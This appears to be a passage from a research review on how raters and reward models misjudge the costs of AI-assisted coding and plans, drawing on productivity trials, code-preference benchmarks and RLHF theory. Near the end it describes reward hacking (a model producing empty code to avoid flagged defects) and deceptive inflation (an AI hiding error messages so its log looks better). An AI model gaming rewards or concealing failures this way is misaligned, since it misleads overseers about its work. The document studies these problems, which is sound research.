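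The person who accepts AI-written code may also not understand it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers understood AI-generated code less well than code they had written themselves. Their own ratings of their understanding matched the measurements, so they could tell that the gap existed. Ten participants still said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". Some accepted the gap for code that was simple, unimportant or easy to check, which may be a sensible way to save time.

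In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from more complete code, but they did worse than chatbot users whose first versions were equally good.

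The students knew they understood less but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. Of all the findings about code, this looks most like underweighting. But nobody had told them they would have to extend the code, and on average the agent's users were no worse off when they did. Their preference would be a mistake only if the time they saved at the start was worth less than the time they later lost.

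## Developers' estimates of their own time

Preferring a coding agent because it is easier, as those students did, makes sense only for someone who knows how long the work takes. Even people who have just done the work can misjudge this. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them time. AI tools have improved greatly since then and probably do save time now. The developers' mistake still matters for training, because an obvious way to correct raters is to ask them again after they have carried out a plan, and they might make the same mistake.

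### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip for nearly every task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers described their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't choose bigger ones for AI.

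On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and logged their working time on each task, including any fixes that a reviewer asked for. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours per task.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with a regression:

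$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{AI} + \delta \log \hat{T} + \varepsilon$$

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *T̂* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the unexplained variation. Including the forecast adjusts for differences in task size. The percentage change in time due to AI is *e* to the power of β, minus 1.

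Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and in a survey at the end of the study they estimated a cut of 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers were good at judging the size of a task. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, much like students' forecasts of when they would finish their theses. They misjudged AI's average effect, but they had some idea of where it would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time.

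Some of the extra time came in small pieces that are easy to overlook. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Some losses were larger, as when one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing away the result and starting again.

### Why doing the work didn't correct the estimate

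The slowdown was calculated from times the developers logged themselves. These logs were accurate. For the tasks that also had screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the recordings. The developers therefore knew how long each task had taken when they finished it. In the survey, they had to estimate how much AI had changed their time over the whole study. This was harder because they had to imagine how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and nobody had done any task both ways.

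Developers would have learned little from studying their own logs. Each finished about 15 tasks, and the trial's margin of error implies that a sample that small could easily show anything from 36% less time to more than twice as much, even if the true slowdown was 19%. With such weak evidence, it was reasonable for a developer to roughly keep their initial opinion, and the average estimate of time saved fell only from 24% to 20%. Averaging the estimates didn't remove the error because the developers had started with the same optimistic opinion.

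Users sometimes underestimate how much time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot in which developers finished a standard task 56% faster with AI but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Developers in both trials reported a moderate saving, although AI had helped one group a great deal and slowed the other down. Two trials are limited evidence, but this is what we would expect if people mostly report what they believed beforehand.

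### Newer tools and developers who won't work without them

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Across more than 800 tasks, work with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Chance could explain either result, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

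The main reason is that many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another never completed a task that the researchers had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

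A refusal to work without AI shows that a developer expects it to help, and the developers in the first trial had expected that too. However, some evidence suggests that developers' expectations in the later experiment were informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD didn't calculate a margin of error for the difference. If the difference is real, the missing tasks would have raised the average saving.

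The first trial had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping important or daunting tasks out of the study, along with large open-ended ones where AI might have saved more time. The 19% slowdown may therefore overstate how much AI slowed these developers overall. Withholding tasks doesn't explain their wrong estimates, because the survey asked only about tasks in the study.

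Company data also suggest that AI now speeds up coding. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times and found that both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity.

It is less clear whether people have become better at estimating the savings. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. METR knew of only one study that had compared such estimates with a field experiment on the same people, its own 2025 trial.

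### Simple tasks that took longer with AI

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error in ordinary people doing very short tasks. Its three studies used 24 tasks, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. Each task had an easy and a harder version, and all took less than five minutes without help.

In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. They used it for 47% of the tasks. A separate group who only read the tasks said they would use it for 33%. For the easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

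The second study measured whether AI saved time. Six hundred people predicted how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need. The researchers randomly assigned a separate sample of 1,001 people to do the tasks with or without the chatbot. Effort is the average of 1-to-7 ratings of things such as mental demand and stress.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
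| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort without AI | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted their unaided time well but misjudged their time with AI, so this wasn't the usual planning fallacy. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had predicted for the entire task. The easy versions took 10 seconds longer with AI than without it (70.2 seconds against 60.2). AI did save time on some of the longer tasks, including about a minute and a half on a five-sentence product review.

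People expected much less from human help, predicting that another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent, would save them only about 11 seconds. If raters make the same mistake about plans, they will overrate plans that rely on AI for many of the steps.

The third study tested whether experience corrects the error. Some of the 592 participants first did two tasks with AI, others did two tasks alone, and a control group did none. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster without AI, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The control group used AI about as often as those who had started alone, so the change in behaviour came from using AI.

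Habit may explain some of this, since participants chose immediately after the first two tasks, and some said they used the chatbot because it was already there. But those who started with AI also had no chance to see how fast they were without it. Similarly, METR's developers never did the same task twice.

Participants in these studies lost only seconds and had little at stake. The chatbot was also an older model, although a faster one wouldn't shorten the time people spend typing a prompt. More important for raters, the experience of doing two tasks made people's beliefs slightly less accurate.

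### When easier work is worth more time

People might reasonably choose a slower method because it is less tiring. In Yu's second study, which randomly assigned participants to use AI or not, AI reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks. In the other two studies, people who chose to use AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, but they may have chosen it because they were finding the tasks hard.

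Programmers' reports on whether AI reduces effort are mixed. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, and another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed was the only reason. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites another study in which most participants preferred Copilot although it improved neither their speed nor their success. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 programmers with AI reported less effort and frustration than 14 without it, but slightly higher mental demand. In a survey described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 51% of technical workers who used agents said the agents had lowered their mental load, and 31% said the agents had raised it.

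So a preference for AI isn't necessarily a mistake. A 19% slowdown adds 23 minutes to a two-hour task, and a tired developer might gladly accept that for an easier afternoon. But METR's developers believed that AI was both easier and faster, so we can't infer from their choices how they would weigh ease against speed, or learn anything about *w*. METR also paid them by the hour, so slower work didn't reduce their income. An employer who pays for those 23 minutes might judge the trade differently.

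To test whether a preference for AI depends on mistaken time estimates, researchers could show developers their measured times and let them choose again. A developer who still preferred AI would be reporting a real benefit, and a reward model should learn from that preference. Even then, people may need help judging the benefit, because Yu's participants overestimated both the time and the effort that AI would save.

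### Measuring the cost

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, but developers who have finished the work believe that AI cut the time to 80 minutes. If every 20 minutes saved adds one unit to a method's score and nothing else matters, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will prefer the AI method 73% of the time. With the correct times, they would prefer it 28% of the time. Collecting more of these ratings would only make the reward model's wrong estimate more precise. Hindsight feedback, which asks for a rating after the consequences are known, therefore won't correct this error if raters have to estimate the time themselves.

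The developers' logs are an example of a simple way to measure time spent. People can record their time as they work, and researchers can then compare many people randomly assigned to different plans, so nobody has to imagine how long the other plan would have taken. Logs are less reliable when someone runs several agents at once, as some developers did in METR's second experiment, because they work on one task while waiting for another.

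The log should also cover everyone who does the work. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, code reviews took longer after agents were adopted, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A developer who logs only their own hours would miss this. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, the survey question about hours saved also leaves out the time people spend on colleagues' AI-generated material.

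Even measured time doesn't fully reflect a plan's value. METR's survey respondents reported a median speed-up of three times but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason may be that people use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one. Saving ten hours on a dashboard like that is worth much less than saving ten hours on necessary work.

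Measurement is also expensive. Paying developers $150 an hour for 246 two-hour tasks cost about $74,000, and the result was still compatible with a slowdown of only 2%. An equally careful comparison for the clinic would require persuading dozens of practices to be randomly assigned either the booking app or text reminders, then counting staff hours for a year.

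## What developers and reward models notice in code beyond correctness

Some implementation costs of code are much easier to measure than a year of a clinic's staff time. A computer can count how much work two programs do or scan them for known security flaws, and researchers can then test whether people and reward models notice which program is better. Developers who compared programs usually recognised the correct one, but in most pairs they couldn't tell which was more secure. Reward models are much better at recognising correct code than maintainable code. This gap seems to depend mainly on their training examples, so it is weak evidence that human raters neglect maintainability.

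### Developers judging correctness, speed and security

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes an early direct comparison of human and model judgments. Its benchmark, CodePrefBench, has 1,364 pairs of Python programs. For 1,219 pairs, the researchers established which program was better by running or scanning the code, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

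Each of the 660 correctness pairs contains a human-written solution and an AI-written one that failed its tests. In the 352 efficiency pairs, both programs work, but one needs fewer processor instructions on a demanding input. The 207 security pairs started from code in which an automated scanner had found a vulnerability. GPT-4o rewrote the code, and the researchers reran the scanner to make sure the flaw was gone.

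Eighteen software developers judged the pairs, with three voting on each. Nearly all had programmed for more than two years, and two-thirds had computer science degrees. Their accuracy was 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. These figures count an undecided pair as half a right answer, so the table uses the published share of undecided pairs to separate them from wrong choices.

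| | Chose the better program | Undecided | Chose the worse program | "Very high" confidence | Minutes per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 31.8% | 6.8 |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 11.3% | about 9 |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | about 9 |

The developers rarely preferred the vulnerable program, but they mostly failed to notice the security flaws. In nearly three-quarters of the security pairs, they thought the two programs were equally secure. When they did choose, they were right 87% of the time. They usually made a choice on efficiency, but in one pair out of five they chose the slower program.

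They spent longer on security and efficiency than on correctness, so haste doesn't explain this. They also didn't realise how much they were missing. All their other confidence ratings were "high", and none were "low".

Developers therefore judged speed and security, which are hard to see by reading code, less well than correctness. But correctness can be hard to see too. In one task, all three developers overlooked the requirement to count only lower-case letters. Liu and colleagues found in the developers' notes that correctness was easier to judge partly because developers could test the programs by hand, while judging speed and security took specialist knowledge. Developers may have done better on correctness partly because they had tried the code.

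A knowledgeable reader could find the security flaws in the text, so they were not strictly hidden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the secure program 98.1% of the time, although it may have recognized some of the fixes from GPT-4o's writing style. Claude was right on only 65.8% of the correctness pairs, far behind the developers. The scanner's labels may also be too strict, because a pattern that is dangerous in a public website can be harmless in a short script. A developer who called such a pair equal may have had good reason to.

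CodePrefBench measured whether developers notice a cost when asked about it, which is different from how much weight they give it. In the remaining 145 pairs, developers chose the program they would use, as in an ordinary preference comparison. The researchers started with 309 tasks and kept only the pairs on which the developers' choices didn't conflict, which suggests that such choices often vary between people.

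Liu and colleagues trained models to compare programs, normally with a prompt that named the criterion. When they left the criterion out, one model's accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and another's from 91.8% to 73.9%. Accuracy on correctness changed much less, rising by 2 points for the first model and falling by 4 or 5 for the second. A general criterion, not specific to security, recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. The models could therefore recognise security flaws but didn't always take them into account unprompted. If people are similar, the developers' 59.7% overstates how much attention security gets in ordinary ratings.

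### Reward models on five criteria

CodePrefBench has no pairs that test maintainability. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested about 50 reward models on roughly 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages, covering correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. A reward model is right about a pair if it scores the better program higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

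| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Security | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B | 88.8% | 61.3% | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 78.3% | 75.5% |
| AceMath-72B | 84.8% | 61.7% | 56.2% | 59.2% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 46.4% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 94.6% | 87.6% |

Nemotron-70B was the best existing model on correctness, but on maintainability it was only 16 percentage points better than guessing. AceCodeRM-32B scored 46.4% on the 1,499 maintainability pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Chance would rarely produce a score that low with so many pairs, so this model seems slightly more likely to pick the less maintainable version. The researchers trained their own reward model, Themis-RM-32B, on examples of all five criteria.

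A few models did much worse than guessing, such as R3-Qwen3-14B, which scored 25% on maintainability. These models write their scores as text, and Paul and colleagues attribute the poor results to the low resolution of such scores. If two programs both get a 7 out of 10, the model has not ranked the better one higher. So these models probably don't prefer messy code.

Most of the maintainability pairs come from single-file changes in public GitHub archives. The researchers used classifiers to find changes that improved readability or style, and kept only those that a reasonably active project had merged and not reversed. Several language models then removed changes that had more than one purpose or no clear one. In each pair, the version after the change counts as the better one, and a language model wrote an instruction that both versions could answer.

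An advantage of these labels is that a project accepted each improvement, but nobody measured whether the new version later saved anyone time. Single-file changes also leave out problems that arise between files, such as the clinic software's second copy of its phone-number function. Language models helped choose the pairs, so the benchmark probably favours improvements that a language model can recognise.

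The gap between correctness and maintainability is partly due to the choice of pairs. Many of the correctness pairs are solutions to programming-contest problems, which reward models handle well. On bug fixes from real projects, most of the existing models did substantially worse. Comparing those bug fixes with the maintainability pairs would be fairer and would show a smaller gap. Maintainability may also be harder to label consistently, since even Themis-RM-32B scored 7 points lower on it than on correctness.

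Like Planorama's plans, these pairs can't measure *w*, because the two versions of a program do the same job. An accuracy near 50% means a model barely responds to maintainability, but a high accuracy doesn't mean it gives maintainability the right weight. Themis-RM-32B usually picks the tidier of two equivalent programs, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would choose a tidy program over a messy one with an extra feature.

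### Whether raters are to blame

A reward model can fail to account for maintainability even if none of its raters are biased, so it may not have learned this from raters who don't care about maintainability.

Paul and colleagues trained several versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, changing the examples each time:

| Training examples | Accuracy on correctness | Accuracy on maintainability |
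|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Maintainability only | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| All five criteria, not named in the prompt | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| All five criteria, named in the prompt | 91.8% | 86.1% |

The version trained only on correctness examples performs much like Nemotron-70B, with about 90% accuracy on correctness and a little over 60% on maintainability. Its maintainability score was low because its code examples never included a choice between a tidy program and a messy one, not because anyone had undervalued maintainability. Adding examples for the other four criteria raised accuracy on maintainability by 20 points, and naming the criterion added another 4.

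The improvement may be smaller in practice. The researchers collected the training examples the same way as most of the test pairs, although from different projects and earlier years. A reward model trained on them learns which changes that method selects, and these may not be the changes that make a maintainer's work easier. Even so, the experiment shows that low accuracy alone isn't evidence of biased raters.

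Many of the reward models in the benchmark didn't learn from human ratings of code. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics. AceCodeRM learned from the results of running programs against tests, which may be why it does so poorly on maintainability, though CodeScaler-8B also learned from running code and reached 73.5%. Data described as "preferences" may not come from human ratings either. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) trained models on six kinds of preference, including security, efficiency and conciseness, but built the examples from an existing set of programming problems instead of asking people which programs they liked.

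Better evidence about people comes from choices that developers made during their own work. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared such choices with those of 13 models, including general models such as GPT-5, models trained as judges, and two reward models. In one of its three datasets, programmers chose which of two AI code completions to insert into the file they were working on. The other two covered edits to existing code and answers to coding questions in a chat.

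To find out what drove the choices, the researchers listed criteria and had a language model record which suggestion in each pair did better on each one. They then fitted separate logistic regressions to the developers' choices and to each model's choices. These regressions give a rough weight for each criterion by estimating how much it shifts the odds that a suggestion is picked. For code completion, the models gave more weight to functionality and less to clarity than the developers did.

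Developers seem to care more about clarity, relative to functionality, than the models do. Inconsistent choices by either group wouldn't fully explain this difference on their own, because they would have lowered that group's weights for both clarity and functionality. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity depends on things such as a team's conventions, which a programmer knows but a model can't see in the file.

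The two reward models were poor at predicting what developers chose. PairRM was right for 51% of completions, 47% of edits and 52% of chat answers. GRM-Gemma-2B was right for 61% of completions, 46% of edits and 53% of chat answers. People disagree, so perfect prediction isn't possible, but in a small sample, a majority of human annotators matched the original developer's choice in 67% to 83% of cases. Both reward models are old and small, with 0.4 billion and 2 billion parameters, and newer ones may do better.

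These developers cared more about readability than the models do, which one would not expect if developers' choices had taught the models to neglect it. But they were choosing code for their own files and would probably have to reread it within minutes. Paid annotators don't have that reason to prefer clear code, so the result fits the idea that people care more about clarity when they have a stake in the code. The result also covers only clarity, which is one part of maintainability, and it doesn't show that the developers gave clarity enough weight.

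None of this rules out that a reward model copies, or even exaggerates, a bias that its raters do have.

### Rewarding quality directly

If raters often miss these costs, an automated tool could score code quality instead. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a tool that gave a program a reward of 1 if it found no defects and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the AI learned to produce empty code or only comments, because these have no defects to find.

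This is the opposite of underweighting costs. A rater who looked only at costs would reject both the booking app and the text reminders and tell the clinic to do nothing, since that is free. The benefit has to count as well, so the researchers added a second reward for the share of tests that a program passes:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{tests}}$$

Here α sets the importance of quality, and code that fails to run gets a reward of −1. The researchers averaged the two rewards (α = 0.5), so a clean program that passes every test gets 1.

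The average still produces odd results for programs that don't earn the full reward. A function that runs without defects but does nothing useful gets 0.5. So does a function that passes every test but lacks a single type annotation, a label for the kind of data it handles. If the second function also fails one test in five, its reward drops to 0.4, and training would favour the useless function over one that nearly works. Yao and colleagues report that their combined reward produced better code than the alternatives they tested, so this weakness may matter little once a model is good enough to reach the full reward often. But it shows how much depends on the relative weight of quality and function, which the formula sets without input from anyone who would use the code.

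The score also covers only part of maintainability. For this part of the reward, the researchers used MyPy, a program that checks Python code for missing type annotations and mismatched data types. Such errors can cause bugs, but MyPy would not flag a duplicate of an existing function or a variable with a confusing name. METR's maintainers rejected some code for quality problems of this broader kind, even though it passed its tests.

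*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found similar failures in other work. In one study, effectively empty output scored 100% on a standard maintainability index. In another, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, an automated tool for finding flaws. Most studies couldn't have detected side effects of this kind. Of the 124 that trained models to write better code, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any kind of quality besides the one they were trying to improve.

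Kadam also trained two versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 with a stricter reward that required a program to pass its tests and have no defects the tools could find. The trained models' code had about 14 fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines than a single attempt by the original models, and neither model began producing empty programs. The larger model's success rate on HumanEval+, an older set of problems, fell from 96% to 88%. Its success rate didn't fall on programming contests held after its training, so the loss may be specific to the old problems, which the model had probably seen before.

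The gain in quality was also narrower when the original model could write four programs and keep the one with the fewest defects. The versions trained on a tool's score were then clearly better only on the kinds of defects that the tools counted. They had no consistent advantage in code complexity or in readability as scored by two language models.

Models have nevertheless become better at writing clean code without special training of this kind. Across 13 current models, those that solved more contest problems also had far fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines, with a correlation of −0.96. Dividing by the number of lines favours long-winded programs, but stronger models also got higher readability scores, and their code decayed less when they extended it repeatedly. Whatever rewards companies now use, more capable models have so far written code that is easier to maintain by these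 measures, though it may still be less maintainable than it should be.

Security remains a much larger problem. On SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects, every leading model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. Working but insecure code was also what the developers in CodePrefBench most often failed to recognise. If raters miss it too, training on their feedback would do little to discourage it. Training that rewards only passing functional tests would have the same effect, and no study here traced the flaws to either cause.

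## How a rater's error passes into a reward model

A reward model learns to predict raters' choices, including the mistaken ones, and the last step of training can then enlarge the mistake. Theory explains how this happens, and experiments have measured similar errors for features of style such as jargon and flattery, but there is much less evidence about implementation costs. The theory also suggests that penalizing expensive plans, an obvious remedy, could teach an AI to leave expenses out of its proposals.

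### When the rater sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* models a rater who reads a log of an AI's work but can't see everything the AI did. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened, averages the value of the possibilities, and tends to prefer the log with the higher average. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns the apparent value of the AI's behaviour, *G*<sub>obs</sub>, instead of its true value, *G*. The rater's error can go in either direction:

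$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad\qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

*E*⁺ is how much the rater overestimates the result, and *E*⁻ is how much the rater underestimates it. A policy, π, is the AI's rule for deciding what to do. *J*(π) is the average true value of a policy's results, *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π) is their average apparent value, and *Ē*⁺(π) and *Ē*⁻(π) are the averages of *E*⁺ and *E*⁻.

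A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with some reference policy, if it looks better to the rater and the rater overestimates it more:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) > \bar{E}^{+}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It shows overjustification if it is truly worse but the rater underestimates it less, so that the AI has given up real value to make a better impression:

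$$J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) < \bar{E}^{-}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Suppose a truly best policy, π\*, doesn't have the highest apparent value, and RLHF selects a policy, π<sub>obs</sub>, that has the highest apparent value but isn't truly best. Then π<sub>obs</sub> must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with π\*.

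The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy, apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value than π\* but a lower true value. Compared with π\*, raters must therefore overestimate its value more or underestimate it less.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on the graphics card. The installation works half the time. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also run the installation with error messages switched off, but a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more point. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped after the driver (1 point in total) or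 hid a failure (−5 in total), and so values the log at the average, −2.

| What the AI does after installing the driver | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

In this example, RLHF trains the AI to hide errors. The installation fails half the time, and the rater then values a result worth −5 at −2, so the average overestimation is 1.5. The rater is already quite suspicious, but RLHF would train the AI to show its errors only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

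More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the AI should stop after the driver. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, both in fact and to the rater, so RLHF selects the attempt. The user ends up 3.5 points worse off than if the AI had stopped, just so the AI doesn't appear to be hiding a failure. When the researchers trained reward models on the choices of simulated raters, the AI behaved as predicted in both cases.

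### How well a hidden cost fits

When the clinic's rater reads only about the booking app's licence fee, choosing the app is deceptive inflation. The text reminders have true and apparent values of 5. The app has a true value of 2 but an apparent value of 8, so choosing it raises the rater's overestimation from 0 to 6. The AI doesn't need to intend to deceive the rater, because the definition refers only to what the rater believes and what RLHF rewards.

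A rater could allow for costs that a plan doesn't mention. If the rater expects the app to have $3,000 of unmentioned costs, half the real figure, the two plans tie. But the allowance has to be specific to the app, because adding the same amount to every plan won't change the ranking. A rater who suspects that every short plan omits something may also push the AI towards overjustification, such as proposing that the clinic pay for a feasibility study before it sends any text messages.

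The model differs from the rating of a real plan in two other ways. Its AI knows exactly what happened, but an AI that proposes a booking system may not know how long the clinic's records take to transfer. The model's rater also reads a log whose contents depend on events, while an AI writes the text of its plan and can choose what to mention. This choice probably makes a cost easier to hide than in the researchers' examples, which deliberately leave it out.

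The model also assumes that the rater's values are right and only the beliefs are wrong. A rater who knows the app's full cost but counts only 30% of it has no false belief, so there is no overestimation by that rater's own values. The arithmetic still applies if *G* stands for the clinic's interests instead of the rater's. Finally, the model's rater averages over every possible history. The researchers acknowledge that people don't reason this way, citing Buehler's work on the planning fallacy among other evidence, but they expect real raters' errors to be at least as harmful.

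If developers knew what a rater believes on seeing each log, they could account for those beliefs in the reward model. In four simulated settings where standard RLHF failed, this correction led to the best policy in three. It failed in the example where the AI hides errors, because the log of a successful installation looks the same whether error messages are on or hidden. Developers can then infer only the average value of the two cases from the ratings, so the reward model can overvalue the one with hidden messages.

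### Learning the rater's bias

Developers rarely know what raters believe, so a natural idea is to have a machine learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions.

They describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer can see that the paper took, say, 35 days, but not how long the student expected it to take. The student may have wanted to finish in 14 days, or may have expected the work to take 60 and been happy to finish that late. Both accounts fit the same behaviour, but the student would welcome help finishing sooner only in the first case.

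Assuming the wrong bias can make matters worse. An AI that attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues joke that it could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

More observations of the same kind don't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals. Shah and colleagues added assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first also needs some tasks where the person's goal is known. It trains a neural network to imitate how the person plans in those tasks, then searches for the goals that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour in the other tasks. The second doesn't use known goals, but assumes the person plans fairly well. It starts with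 a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusts the network and the inferred goals together.

They tested these algorithms on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids with rewards and hazards. Half of the people also made random slips. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume only random slips | Learn the bias, some goals known | Learn the bias, no goals known |
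|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with random slips | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

Learning the bias worked better on average. The case most like a rater who underestimates what could go wrong with a plan is the overconfident person, who walks close to hazards because they underestimate the chance of slipping into one. For this person, learning the bias had little or no advantage over the better of the two fixed assumptions. But nobody would know in advance which assumption was better, and the wrong one could be disastrous.

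The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For a person who plans perfectly, the two algorithms achieved about 87% and 86%, compared with 98.1% for exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the gain from learning the bias. But exact calculation assumed near-perfect planning. In their results, it fell to 8.7% for an otherwise unbiased person who made random slips, and it averaged 71.9% across all 12. Real raters are inconsistent, so learning the bias may be worth more than Shah and colleagues conclude.

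A developer could adapt the first algorithm by having raters judge some plans whose costs and benefits someone has already measured. Suppose the developer finds that raters count only 30% of every cost. Subtracting the missing 70% corrects the scores whether the raters underestimate costs or underweight them. For the clinic, this lowers the app's score from 7.6 to 2 and the reminders' score from 6.4 to 5, their true values.

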